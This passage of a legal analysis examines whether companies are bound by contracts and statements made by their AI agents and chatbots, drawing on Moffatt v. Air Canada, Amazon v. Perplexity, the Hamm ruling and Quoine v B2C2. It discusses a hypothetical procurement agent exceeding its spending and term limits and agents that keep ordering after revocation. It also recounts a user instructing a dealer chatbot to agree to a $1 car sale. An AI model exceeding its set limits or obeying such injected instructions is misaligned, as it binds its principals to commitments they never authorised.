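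As evidence of authority, account credentials fall somewhere between a domain and a title. They show that the company gave the software access to an account, which may exist only for placing orders. But Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation without establishing whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. FBT Gibbons adds that a merchant often sees only a request from an agent that a platform recognises. If the platform chose what the merchant would see, the merchant may struggle to trace its belief that the agent had authority to anything the principal did.

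Past orders that the company has paid for can give a vendor reason to believe the agent has authority, but only for similar purchases. Ten monthly purchases at $800 give the vendor little reason to believe the agent can sign a three-year contract.

Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, apparent agency can never rest solely on the acts of the alleged agent, so a human impostor who claims to be a director gains no power from the claim. It is less clear what happens when an AI agent writes, "I am authorised to approve contracts up to $200,000." If courts treat the software like a human agent, that statement cannot by itself establish apparent agency, but if they treat it as a tool, the statement is arguably the company's own, just as a letter typed on its typewriter would be. The rule depends on the agent and the company being separate persons, and courts will have to decide whether to keep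 it when the company is the only person involved.

### Authority that outlasts the agent

A principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, this does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. Lawyers call this *lingering authority*. The exam-preparation site Gaodun, citing *Willis Faber & Co Ltd v Joyce* (1911), gives the same rule for English law, under which a principal may remain liable for a former agent's acts unless it informs the outsiders who had dealt with that agent.

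An agent can keep making commitments after a company tries to switch it off or restrict it, because the change is often incomplete. The company may stop the agent on its main system while a scheduled job keeps placing orders, or remove its purchasing role while a second copy still has the login. It may also cut the spending limit in the central policy while a running copy works from the old instructions. In each case the vendor sees the same address and account as before, so it has no reason to think anything has changed.

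Section 3.10 makes a revocation effective when the agent has notice of it. A human agent has notice after hearing the news or having reason to know it. Software has no obvious equivalent, although a sensible candidate is the moment when the new setting takes effect on every running copy. The vendor's position doesn't depend on which moment is chosen, because the vendor doesn't learn of the revocation from an internal change of settings, and the company has to write to the vendor about it.

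Silence can create liability even if the company never represented that the agent had authority. Section 2.05 covers a person who carelessly caused an outsider to believe a transaction was on that person's account. It also covers a person who knew of such a belief, knew others might act on it, and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must have justifiably changed its position to its detriment. A company could be liable on this basis if it finds a vendor's welcome email in its retired agent's mailbox and leaves it unanswered while the vendor assigns engineers to the account.

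### Can a program have authority at all?

The main objection to applying apparent authority to AI agents comes from the Restatement. The official comment to section 1.04 says that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and describes programs, "at present", as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kleinberger agrees. If a program cannot be an agent, it is hard to see how it could have an agent's apparent authority.

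Section 2.03 refers to power held by "an agent or other actor", so the doctrine does not require a true agency relationship. A vendor could cite those words in reply, but they are a thin basis for including software. They obviously cover people who merely appear to be agents, such as an employee whose authority ended last week, and DeMott, who drafted them, insists that an agent must be a person.

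The objection helps the company much less than it might hope, because if the agent is only an instrumentality, the vendor can use the tool argument. The vendor then need not prove that the company's words or conduct suggested the agent had authority, or that the vendor reasonably believed it did. A company might do better under agency law. When a human agent has neither actual nor apparent authority, the principal is not bound unless it ratifies the deal or another rule, such as estoppel, makes it answerable. The tool argument leaves the company no similar defense based on lack of authority, although contract law's rules on mistake and on what the other side could reasonably believe still apply.

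This explains why some scholars want to apply agency law to software. Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in 2011 that sufficiently capable programs should be treated as the legal agents of their users. Their main aim was to protect both the users and the people who deal with the programs, using rules courts already understand, rather than to give programs rights. A decade earlier, Anthony Bellia had used agency principles to decide when contracts made by autonomous software should be binding.

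Lauren Scholz takes a more limited position. Gilbert + Tobin reports that she would treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them, which lets a court apply agency rules to contracts without making the software a legal person. She also argues that a principal's vague instructions cannot supply the objectively manifested intent that a contractual promise requires. That argument would help a company that told its agent only to "get us good software", but a company that set a clear limit could use it only to show what it did not intend.

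Other scholars find agency law useful but don't want courts to apply it to software in this way. Kolt warns that its usual remedies may not work, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement are hard to apply to systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl use it to specify harms that designers should prevent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and would judge their conduct by objective standards, holding the people and companies behind them responsible. None of these accounts would help the company much in getting out of an ordinary purchase.

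A scholar named Oliver would not use agency law at all. In Gilbert + Tobin's summary of his theory, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Judges then don't have to ask what the program believed or intended. But an offer inferred from conduct covers only what a reasonable person would think it covers. If a company deploys an agent to buy stationery, few vendors could reasonably read that as an offer to buy an aircraft. Oliver's theory therefore needs a test of reasonable belief much like the one in section 2.03.

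The disagreement has little effect on routine transactions, where the company is bound under all these theories. It matters most for deals that were both outside the agent's instructions and odd enough to make a careful vendor hesitate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a US appeals court also called an AI agent a tool, though the case was about computer access. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

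Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use its store. Perplexity declined to adopt a label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but stays pending the appeal kept it from taking effect, according to Mondaq (2026).

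The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user, not the assistant, had therefore accessed Amazon's site. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals.

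On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a district judge had narrowed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

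The August ruling did not hold that a user who accesses a website through an AI agent also places the order. That inference is easy to draw, and a vendor will certainly cite the ruling to support it, but the court disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI", confined its holding to "access" under the statute on the record before it, and expressly left tort claims open.

The two questions should be kept apart for better reasons than this disclaimer. Amazon sued the maker of the tool, and no user was complaining about a purchase, so the court never had to consider an assistant that had disobeyed its user. The court was deciding who accessed a computer and, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, did not focus on whether Perplexity had authorisation. A contract dispute depends on what each side's conduct conveyed to the other, which has no bearing on whose browser connected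 to a server. The rule of lenity does not apply to such a dispute either, because disowning a subscription carries no criminal penalty.

The architecture also mattered. Ropes & Gray observes that the result under the hacking statute might be different if the AI company's servers contacted a website directly. It would be strange for a company's contractual obligations to depend on the same detail, because identical purchases through the user's browser and through a cloud server look the same to the seller who ships the goods.

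Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, notes that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online. He asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. The court said in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through private terms of service for its users.

In LinkedIn's earlier dispute with hiQ, a company that scraped data from its site, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data was not access "without authorization" under the hacking statute. But later that year the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a consent judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

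### Terms that assign the agent's acts to the account holder

Online account terms commonly make the holder responsible for activity under the account. A seller can go further and provide that any order placed with the account's credentials is the holder's order, whether a person or a program placed it. A company that accepts such a term has agreed in advance how orders will be attributed, so the seller need not show that the agent had authority, and the company's internal limit is irrelevant unless the terms mention it. UNCITRAL's model law, described earlier, likewise gives priority to the parties' agreement on attribution.

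The argument's strength depends on who accepted the terms. If an employee opened the account and agreed to them, the company is in a weak position. If the AI agent opened the account or accepted a revised version of the terms, the vendor is relying on an act of the agent to prove that the agent's acts bind the company. The vendor then has to show on other grounds that the acceptance bound the company, either because the company was itself acting through a tool or because the agent had apparent authority to accept.

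A clause that makes a customer "responsible for all activity" may be meant for stolen passwords, and a company could argue that it allocates losses without making the company a party to every contract that appears in its name. A clause that mentions orders and automated systems would protect the vendor better. Either clause applies only between the customer and that vendor, so each new vendor needs its own. In the EU and the UK, a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, but a company buying for its business has much less protection.

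Since the Amazon ruling, law firms have advised retailers to revise their terms. Mondaq recommends that they explicitly prohibit automated agents. A prohibition helps a retailer keep agents out, while a term that assigns an agent's orders to the account holder helps it enforce the orders of agents that get in. A retailer may want both, and could draft its terms so that customers who break the ban still have to pay for what their agents ordered.

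### The $144,000 subscription on each argument

If a US court treats the procurement agent as a tool, the company accepted the 36-month subscription when its software did. The limits of $10,000 an order and 12 months then resemble settings that failed, and the company is responsible for that failure. The company's best response is that it deployed the software to make small purchases and this was a different sort of transaction. That argument is hard to sustain, because the agent's job was to buy from vendors and it did so, and nobody outside the company could see the limits it exceeded.

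Apparent authority is less certain. The domain alone would not establish it, as it did not for the seller of the railcars. The account helps the vendor, particularly if the company opened it for purchasing and connected the agent to it. The vendor's case is strong if an employee introduced the agent as the company's buyer, or if the company honoured earlier subscriptions of similar length. If every previous order was for a few hundred dollars, a careful vendor might have asked a person to confirm a three-year commitment. The $4,000 monthly charge also helps the vendor, since that is an ordinary software bill for many companies.

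Some state laws could also prevent the vendor from enforcing the contract. Under section 3.02 of the Restatement, if the law requires written evidence of an agent's authority to make a contract, the principal is not bound without that evidence. Some states may require it for a three-year contract. The company's written instructions would not meet the requirement, because they authorised terms of 12 months at most. The vendor could still succeed if it had reasonably relied on something the company had done and changed its position to its detriment, for example by building a custom integration.

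The account terms could settle the matter more quickly than either of these arguments. If an employee had accepted a clause making all orders through the account binding on its holder, the vendor would probably need little else to hold the company to the order. But the same terms might require a signed order form for any commitment longer than a year. The company could then argue that the vendor had ignored its own procedure, and that the agent's click was never a valid way to buy three years of software.

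## Can an agent's statement create obligations without a contract?

Suppose the vendor's terms did require a signed order form, so the agent's click did not form a contract. The vendor may still have a claim if the agent also wrote, "We're committed to three years, please start on the integration", and the vendor's engineers then spent a month on it. That claim would rest on the agent's statement and the work the vendor did because of it.

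Several bodies of law can hold a company liable for a statement alone, and some give the agent's authority much less weight than contract law does. According to Mondaq, a customer-service chatbot may have no power to change an agreement, but its answer can still mislead a customer or cause the company to miss a dispute deadline.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page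 of the site, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had discussed applying after travel. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

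Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, for which a claimant in Canada must prove five things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
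5. The reliance caused the claimant a loss.

The duty of care followed from the relationship between an airline and its customer, and the airline's own web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) attribute the theory to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

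He also found the reliance reasonable. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust its "Bereavement travel" page more than its chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. The airline also mentioned terms in its tariff (its published conditions of carriage), but this defence failed too because it did not produce them.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. The individual amounts in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two addition errors appear to have reduced the damages by C$20.

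The damages happened to match what Moffatt would have saved if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's answer. The two amounts will not always match, because damages for misrepresentation compensate people for the harm a false statement caused and do not enforce the statement as a promise. A shopper who is wrongly told of an 80% discount, but spends nothing in reliance on it, probably has no loss to recover through this kind of claim.

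*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Rivers decided it on written submissions, with an employee representing the airline, and Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. In an email exchange among private-law scholars, Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether the missing tariff terms would have held up against a consumer. Steve Hedley thought the analysis rather superficial. The negligence finding is the most open to challenge, since Rivers heard nothing about how Air Canada had tested its chatbot, and a company with good testing records could contest that element.

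Rivers did not consider whether the chatbot had authority to describe the refund policy. Many US states recognise a similar claim for careless false information given in the course of business. In those states, a principal can be liable for a human agent's misrepresentation if the agent had apparent authority to make the statement. As of June, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) had found no comparable US decision about a company's chatbot.

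### Promises, waivers and warranties

The vendor whose engineers started work early would probably rely on *promissory estoppel*. Under section 90 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Contracts, which many US courts follow, the vendor must show that the company made a promise it should reasonably have expected the vendor to act on, that the vendor did so, and that enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice. A court can limit the remedy, for example to the cost of the wasted month.

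Authority still matters because the promise has to be the company's, so the vendor again needs the tool argument or apparent authority. Promissory estoppel is narrower in English law. It can stop a party from going back on a promise not to enforce its existing rights, but since *Combe v Combe* (1951) a party generally cannot sue on it alone.

*Waiver* means giving up a right. US courts usually require proof that the party knew of the right and intended to give it up, though conduct can show both. Suppose a company's scheduling agent tells a supplier that "a week late is fine", and the supplier moves its drivers to another job. For sales of goods, section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party retract a waiver of future performance with reasonable notice, unless the other side has acted on the waiver in a way that would make retraction unjust. The company could therefore insist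 on punctuality next month but probably not for this delivery. It could also object that a scheduling agent had no authority to give up its rights, an objection that is stronger here than against a claim of misrepresentation.

An agent can also affect deadlines by mishandling the messages it receives. Mondaq gives two examples from US consumer finance:

- Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer's spoken or written notice of an error can start the bank's duty to investigate. The bank may require written confirmation within 10 business days, but the spoken notice starts the process.
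- Under Regulation Z, a formal notice of a credit billing error generally has to be in writing and reach the creditor's designated address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error.

A message to a chatbot may not count as formal notice under Regulation Z. But if the chatbot replies that it has opened a dispute, the customer may see no reason to write to the proper address and so miss the deadline. The customer could then argue that the creditor caused the delay.

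An *express warranty* requires a sale, but it can add a term that no employee approved. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller creates one by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "guarantee" or intend to create a warranty. If a sales agent tells a buyer that a pump can handle seawater, that is probably a warranty, but "our best pump" is only sales talk. This claim is easier to prove than negligent misrepresentation because the buyer does not have to show carelessness.

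The seller may object that its agent had no authority to describe the goods, but this is hard to argue when the seller put the bot on its own product page. A clause stating that the signed document is the whole agreement is often a better defence, because it can keep earlier chat messages out of the contract.

### Consumer-protection law and the Hamm ruling

Consumer-protection law often requires less proof than any of these claims. The US Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission does not have to show that the business intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. Consumers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but state laws often let them sue, on terms that vary by state.

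A German case from 2026 shows how little the agent's authority matters under such rules. In April 2025, the chatbot of the beauty clinic Aesthetify answered a question about the clinic's two managing directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. It said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training, and offered an appointment. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent the clinic a warning letter. The clinic switched the chatbot off and later added an instruction and a keyword filter to prevent such answers, but refused to sign an undertaking, so the association sued.

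The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it had made the error, and that its contractor had trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic under Germany's unfair-competition statute. The court said that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communicating with patients, and that the clinic had proved it had enough control over the answers by fixing the problem quickly. It compared the chatbot to an online generator of contract documents. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated that generator's output in 2021 as its provider's own commercial conduct.

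The association did not have to prove that any patient had booked an appointment because of the answer. The clinic has to pay €260 in costs and faces fines of up to €250,000 for each further breach. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm case may start a trend of courts "effectively" holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. Strict liability describes Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where negligence was at least formally an element. DLA Piper also reports that a 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and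 foreseeability.

### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about an explicit promise. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked an AI app about a university, and the app gave false information about its campus. When Liang challenged it, the app promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* puts the sum at 100,000 yuan. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

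The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Sixth Tone reports that the judges held that the AI could not make a binding expression of intent because it had no civil status, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that Liang had not shown any concrete harm.

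The reasoning about intent conflicts with the US statutes, under which software can form contracts without any human review. But Liang would probably have lost under the reasoning in *Moffatt* too. The app was a general-purpose tool and the promise was unrelated to what the developer sold, so relying on it was hardly reasonable. The chatbot in *Moffatt* was describing the airline's own refunds, which made it much easier to believe.

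### Public statements and their audiences

A reply to one customer usually gives only that customer a reason to rely on it, while a public post reaches several audiences with different legal rights.

If an agent publishes a false statement about a product, buyers may have a warranty claim and a regulator may treat the statement as deceptive. In the United States, a competitor that loses sales can also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

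If the company's shares are publicly traded and the post also claims that the product has doubled its revenue, US securities law applies. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company made a material false statement with intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessly, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts can presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market, so an investor may not need to have read the post. Software has no intentions, so the argument would probably be about whether the people who let it publish unchecked were reckless. Correcting the post may not prevent a claim, because investors often prove their loss by the fall in the share price that follows a correction. Additional rules apply to reports that executives must certify.

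An *admission* is a statement that an opponent can use as evidence. If an AI agent emails a customer, "The delay was our fault", it creates no new debt, but the customer can show the email to a court. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets a party use statements by the other side's agents and employees on matters within their job. The company could object that software is neither an agent nor an employee, but the email may then fall outside the US hearsay rule altogether, because that rule excludes only statements by persons. The company can contradict the email at trial, though it will have to explain why its own system wrote it. Rule 408 restricts the use of statements made in settlement talks, but a routine reply to a complaint may not qualify.

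The US Supreme Court considered a damaging public statement of this kind in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The society, ASME, publishes engineering codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, whose device had a time delay, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

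John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. By calling it "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the full subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. The reply suggested that devices with a time delay were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

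The Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because its agents had acted with apparent authority, even though they had meant to help McDonnell & Miller and not ASME. Justice Blackmun explained that when a person appears to speak for an organisation, the organisation's reputation gives weight to what they say. He rejected a rule that would have made ASME liable only if it had ratified the statement, because it would reward an organisation for not finding out what its agents were doing.

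Hydrolevel lost business because customers relied on the letter, although Hydrolevel itself had not. ASME clarified in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

The case concerned people, and the doubts about whether software can have apparent authority apply here too. But the letter went out much as a reply might if a company used an AI agent to answer technical enquiries, with an employee's name at the bottom and nobody checking the content. The company would find it difficult to argue that such a reply was unofficial.

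### Do disclaimers make reliance unreasonable?

Many chatbots carry a warning that their answers may be wrong. If a claim requires reasonable reliance, the company can argue that nobody who saw the warning should have trusted the answer.

The decision that best supports that argument is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a Georgia state court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that such tools make things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. AEI notes that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link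 he had supplied and had no information about the period in question.

That ruling concerned defamation and an unusually well-informed reader of a general-purpose tool, unlike a traveller asking an airline about its own fares. The *Moffatt* decision mentions no disclaimer, so it did not test the defence. But Rivers's view that customers need not double-check one part of a website against another would make a general warning less persuasive.

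Google made a related argument in Munich, where two publishers complained that its AI-generated search summaries had linked them to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources. The regional court rejected this in May 2026, saying that the summaries would be much less useful if people generally regarded them as unreliable. But Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the summary carried no visible warning, so the court did not decide whether one would have helped. The Hamm clinic also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, and also lost.

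Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one of several relevant facts. A general warning counts for less when the company puts its chatbot inside a customer's account, invites important questions, answers them without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person. A specific warning next to the answer, such as "I can't confirm refunds; please check with an employee before you book", should count for much more, because the customer then knows which statement to doubt and how to check it.

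Even a good disclaimer may not defeat claims that don't depend on reliance. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller that has told a buyer a pump can handle seawater generally cannot cancel that warranty with a contradictory disclaimer, although a written contract may exclude earlier statements. The Federal Trade Commission likewise looks at the overall impression a message gives, so small print will not necessarily keep a confident false answer from being deceptive.

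## How can a principal get out of a commitment its agent made?

Even when an agent's acceptance counts as the company's own, the company may be able to get out of the commitment. It can argue that the contract is *void*, meaning it never had any effect, or *voidable*, meaning the company may choose to cancel it. Most such arguments require the company to show that the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

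### When the counterparty knew better

A vendor that knew of the $10,000 limit cannot rely on apparent authority to enforce the $144,000 subscription. An employee might have mentioned the limit to the vendor's salesperson. The agent might also have disclosed it, since a language model can repeat its instructions in a message, such as "my limit is $10,000 an order, but I accept."

The vendor's knowledge also matters under the tool argument, even though that argument does not depend on the agent's authority. Under the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a party cannot hold another to words that it knows the other does not mean. A price can be low enough to show, by itself, that the other party does not mean it.

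In December 2023, the entrepreneur Chris Bakke tested the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, by telling it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe, which sells for more than $50,000, and said his budget was $1. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer did not supply the car, and no court is known to have ruled on the exchange.

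The low price alone would not have been a defence, because US courts generally do not ask whether a price is adequate. The dealer's better argument is that Bakke had told the chatbot what to say and could not have believed the dealer meant to sell a Tahoe for $1.

*AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) draws on a CBC report about a car dealer whose chatbot offered to buy Zack Giacomelli's BMW X3 for enough to pay off his loan. The dealer soon called to revoke the offer. Hughes considers the price quite reasonable, so the dealer would struggle to argue that Giacomelli should have spotted an error.

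The dealer may not need that argument, because in common-law systems a party can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. The result would depend on whether the chatbot's message was a firm offer or only an estimate, and on whether Giacomelli had accepted before the call. No ruling is known in this dispute either.

### Mistake

If a price is odd but not absurd, a company might rely on the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood apply section 153 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Contracts to AI agents. Under that section, a party that alone made a mistake can cancel the contract if four conditions hold:

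1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which that party made the contract.
2. It had a material effect that hurt that party.
3. That party does not bear the risk of the mistake.
4. The other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair.

In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel might have reason to know of the mistake if the agent's reservation note mentioned a conference in Texas. The customer may have more trouble with the third condition. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are so well known for departing from instructions that anyone who uses one accepts the risk.

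A court could well decide that a business bears the risk of its agent's mistakes. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts lets a judge place the risk of a mistake on a party when that is reasonable in the circumstances, and the business chose the agent, configured it and decided that nobody would review its orders.

The common law in England and Singapore is stricter. The mistake must concern a term of the contract, and the other side must actually have known of it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound, although the trade and the parties' own negotiations had used prices per piece. The English court held that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the offer expressed the sellers' real intention. In Singapore's *Digilandmall* case (2005), a website listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600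 of them. The courts found that the buyers knew of the error and held the contracts void. Under the test in that case, a buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake also counts as knowing of it.

In both cases a person had read the price before agreeing to it. When two programs make a contract at night, nobody has.

### Quoine v B2C2

The leading decision on that situation is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran the cryptocurrency exchange in the dispute mentioned earlier and was also its main market-maker, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that other customers could trade. By its own estimate, it made about 98% of the market-making trades. Its program set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a change that the program needed. The program lost access to outside prices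 and stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing offers dwindled over the next six days.

B2C2, another market-maker, used software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

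On 19 April, the shortage of orders led Quoine's platform to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was eventually B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. The customers did not have that much bitcoin in their accounts. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

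Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the agreement. Quoine therefore needed to show that the trades could be set aside for mistake.

Chief Justice Menon, writing for four of the five judges, rejected this defence. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail. That was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not about a term of the contracts, because both sides' programs had worked exactly as their programmers intended. Even if such a mistake had been enough, B2C2 had not known about it.

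To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority considered what its programmer, Boonen, had known from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed, because nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The period extends beyond the programming because someone might later learn of another party's error and leave the program running to profit from it.

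On the evidence, Boonen had not done this. The trial judge accepted that he had included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had already lowered it twice. He didn't know about Quoine's technical problem before the trades. When he saw them the next morning, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the email little weight because the contracts already existed by then.

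The legal scholars Low and Mik had called it unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer. They warned that a party could escape the law of mistake by trading through software, since the party would never know about a contract when it was made. The majority replied that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not its details.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew of the trades and the state of the market would have thought, which Boonen's email showed. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. In his view, the majority's test left out the market conditions at the time of the trade, which a judge would normally consider central. He would have made the trades voidable, partly because Quoine could reverse them without harming B2C2 or anyone else. If B2C2's program had already resold the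 bitcoin to an innocent buyer, a court could have refused to undo the trades.

The majority thought that traders who agree to deal through programs, and do not bargain for a chance to review the results, should accept what the programs do. This argument is strong on an exchange, where cancelling one trade can disrupt many later ones, but weaker for a single purchase between two companies, which they can often undo without affecting anyone else.

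### From fixed programs to language models

The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence.

*Quoine* is hard to apply to language models mainly because nobody can list in advance the prices a model would accept, even if an engineer removes nearly all the randomness from its answers. Boonen chose the 10 bitcoin figure himself, so a court could ask him why. Suppose a vendor's AI agent negotiates a price that only a confused buyer would pay. Nobody at the vendor chose the price, and the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the deal. A court that examined the programmer's state of mind would usually find nothing, so the buyer could almost never prove that the vendor had known of the mistake.

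A court could adapt the test by considering the person who runs the agent, whom the majority mentions alongside the programmer. It could ask what the vendor's staff told the agent to do and what they learned before the contract was formed. An instruction to accept every order and never query an apparent error would be good evidence against the vendor.

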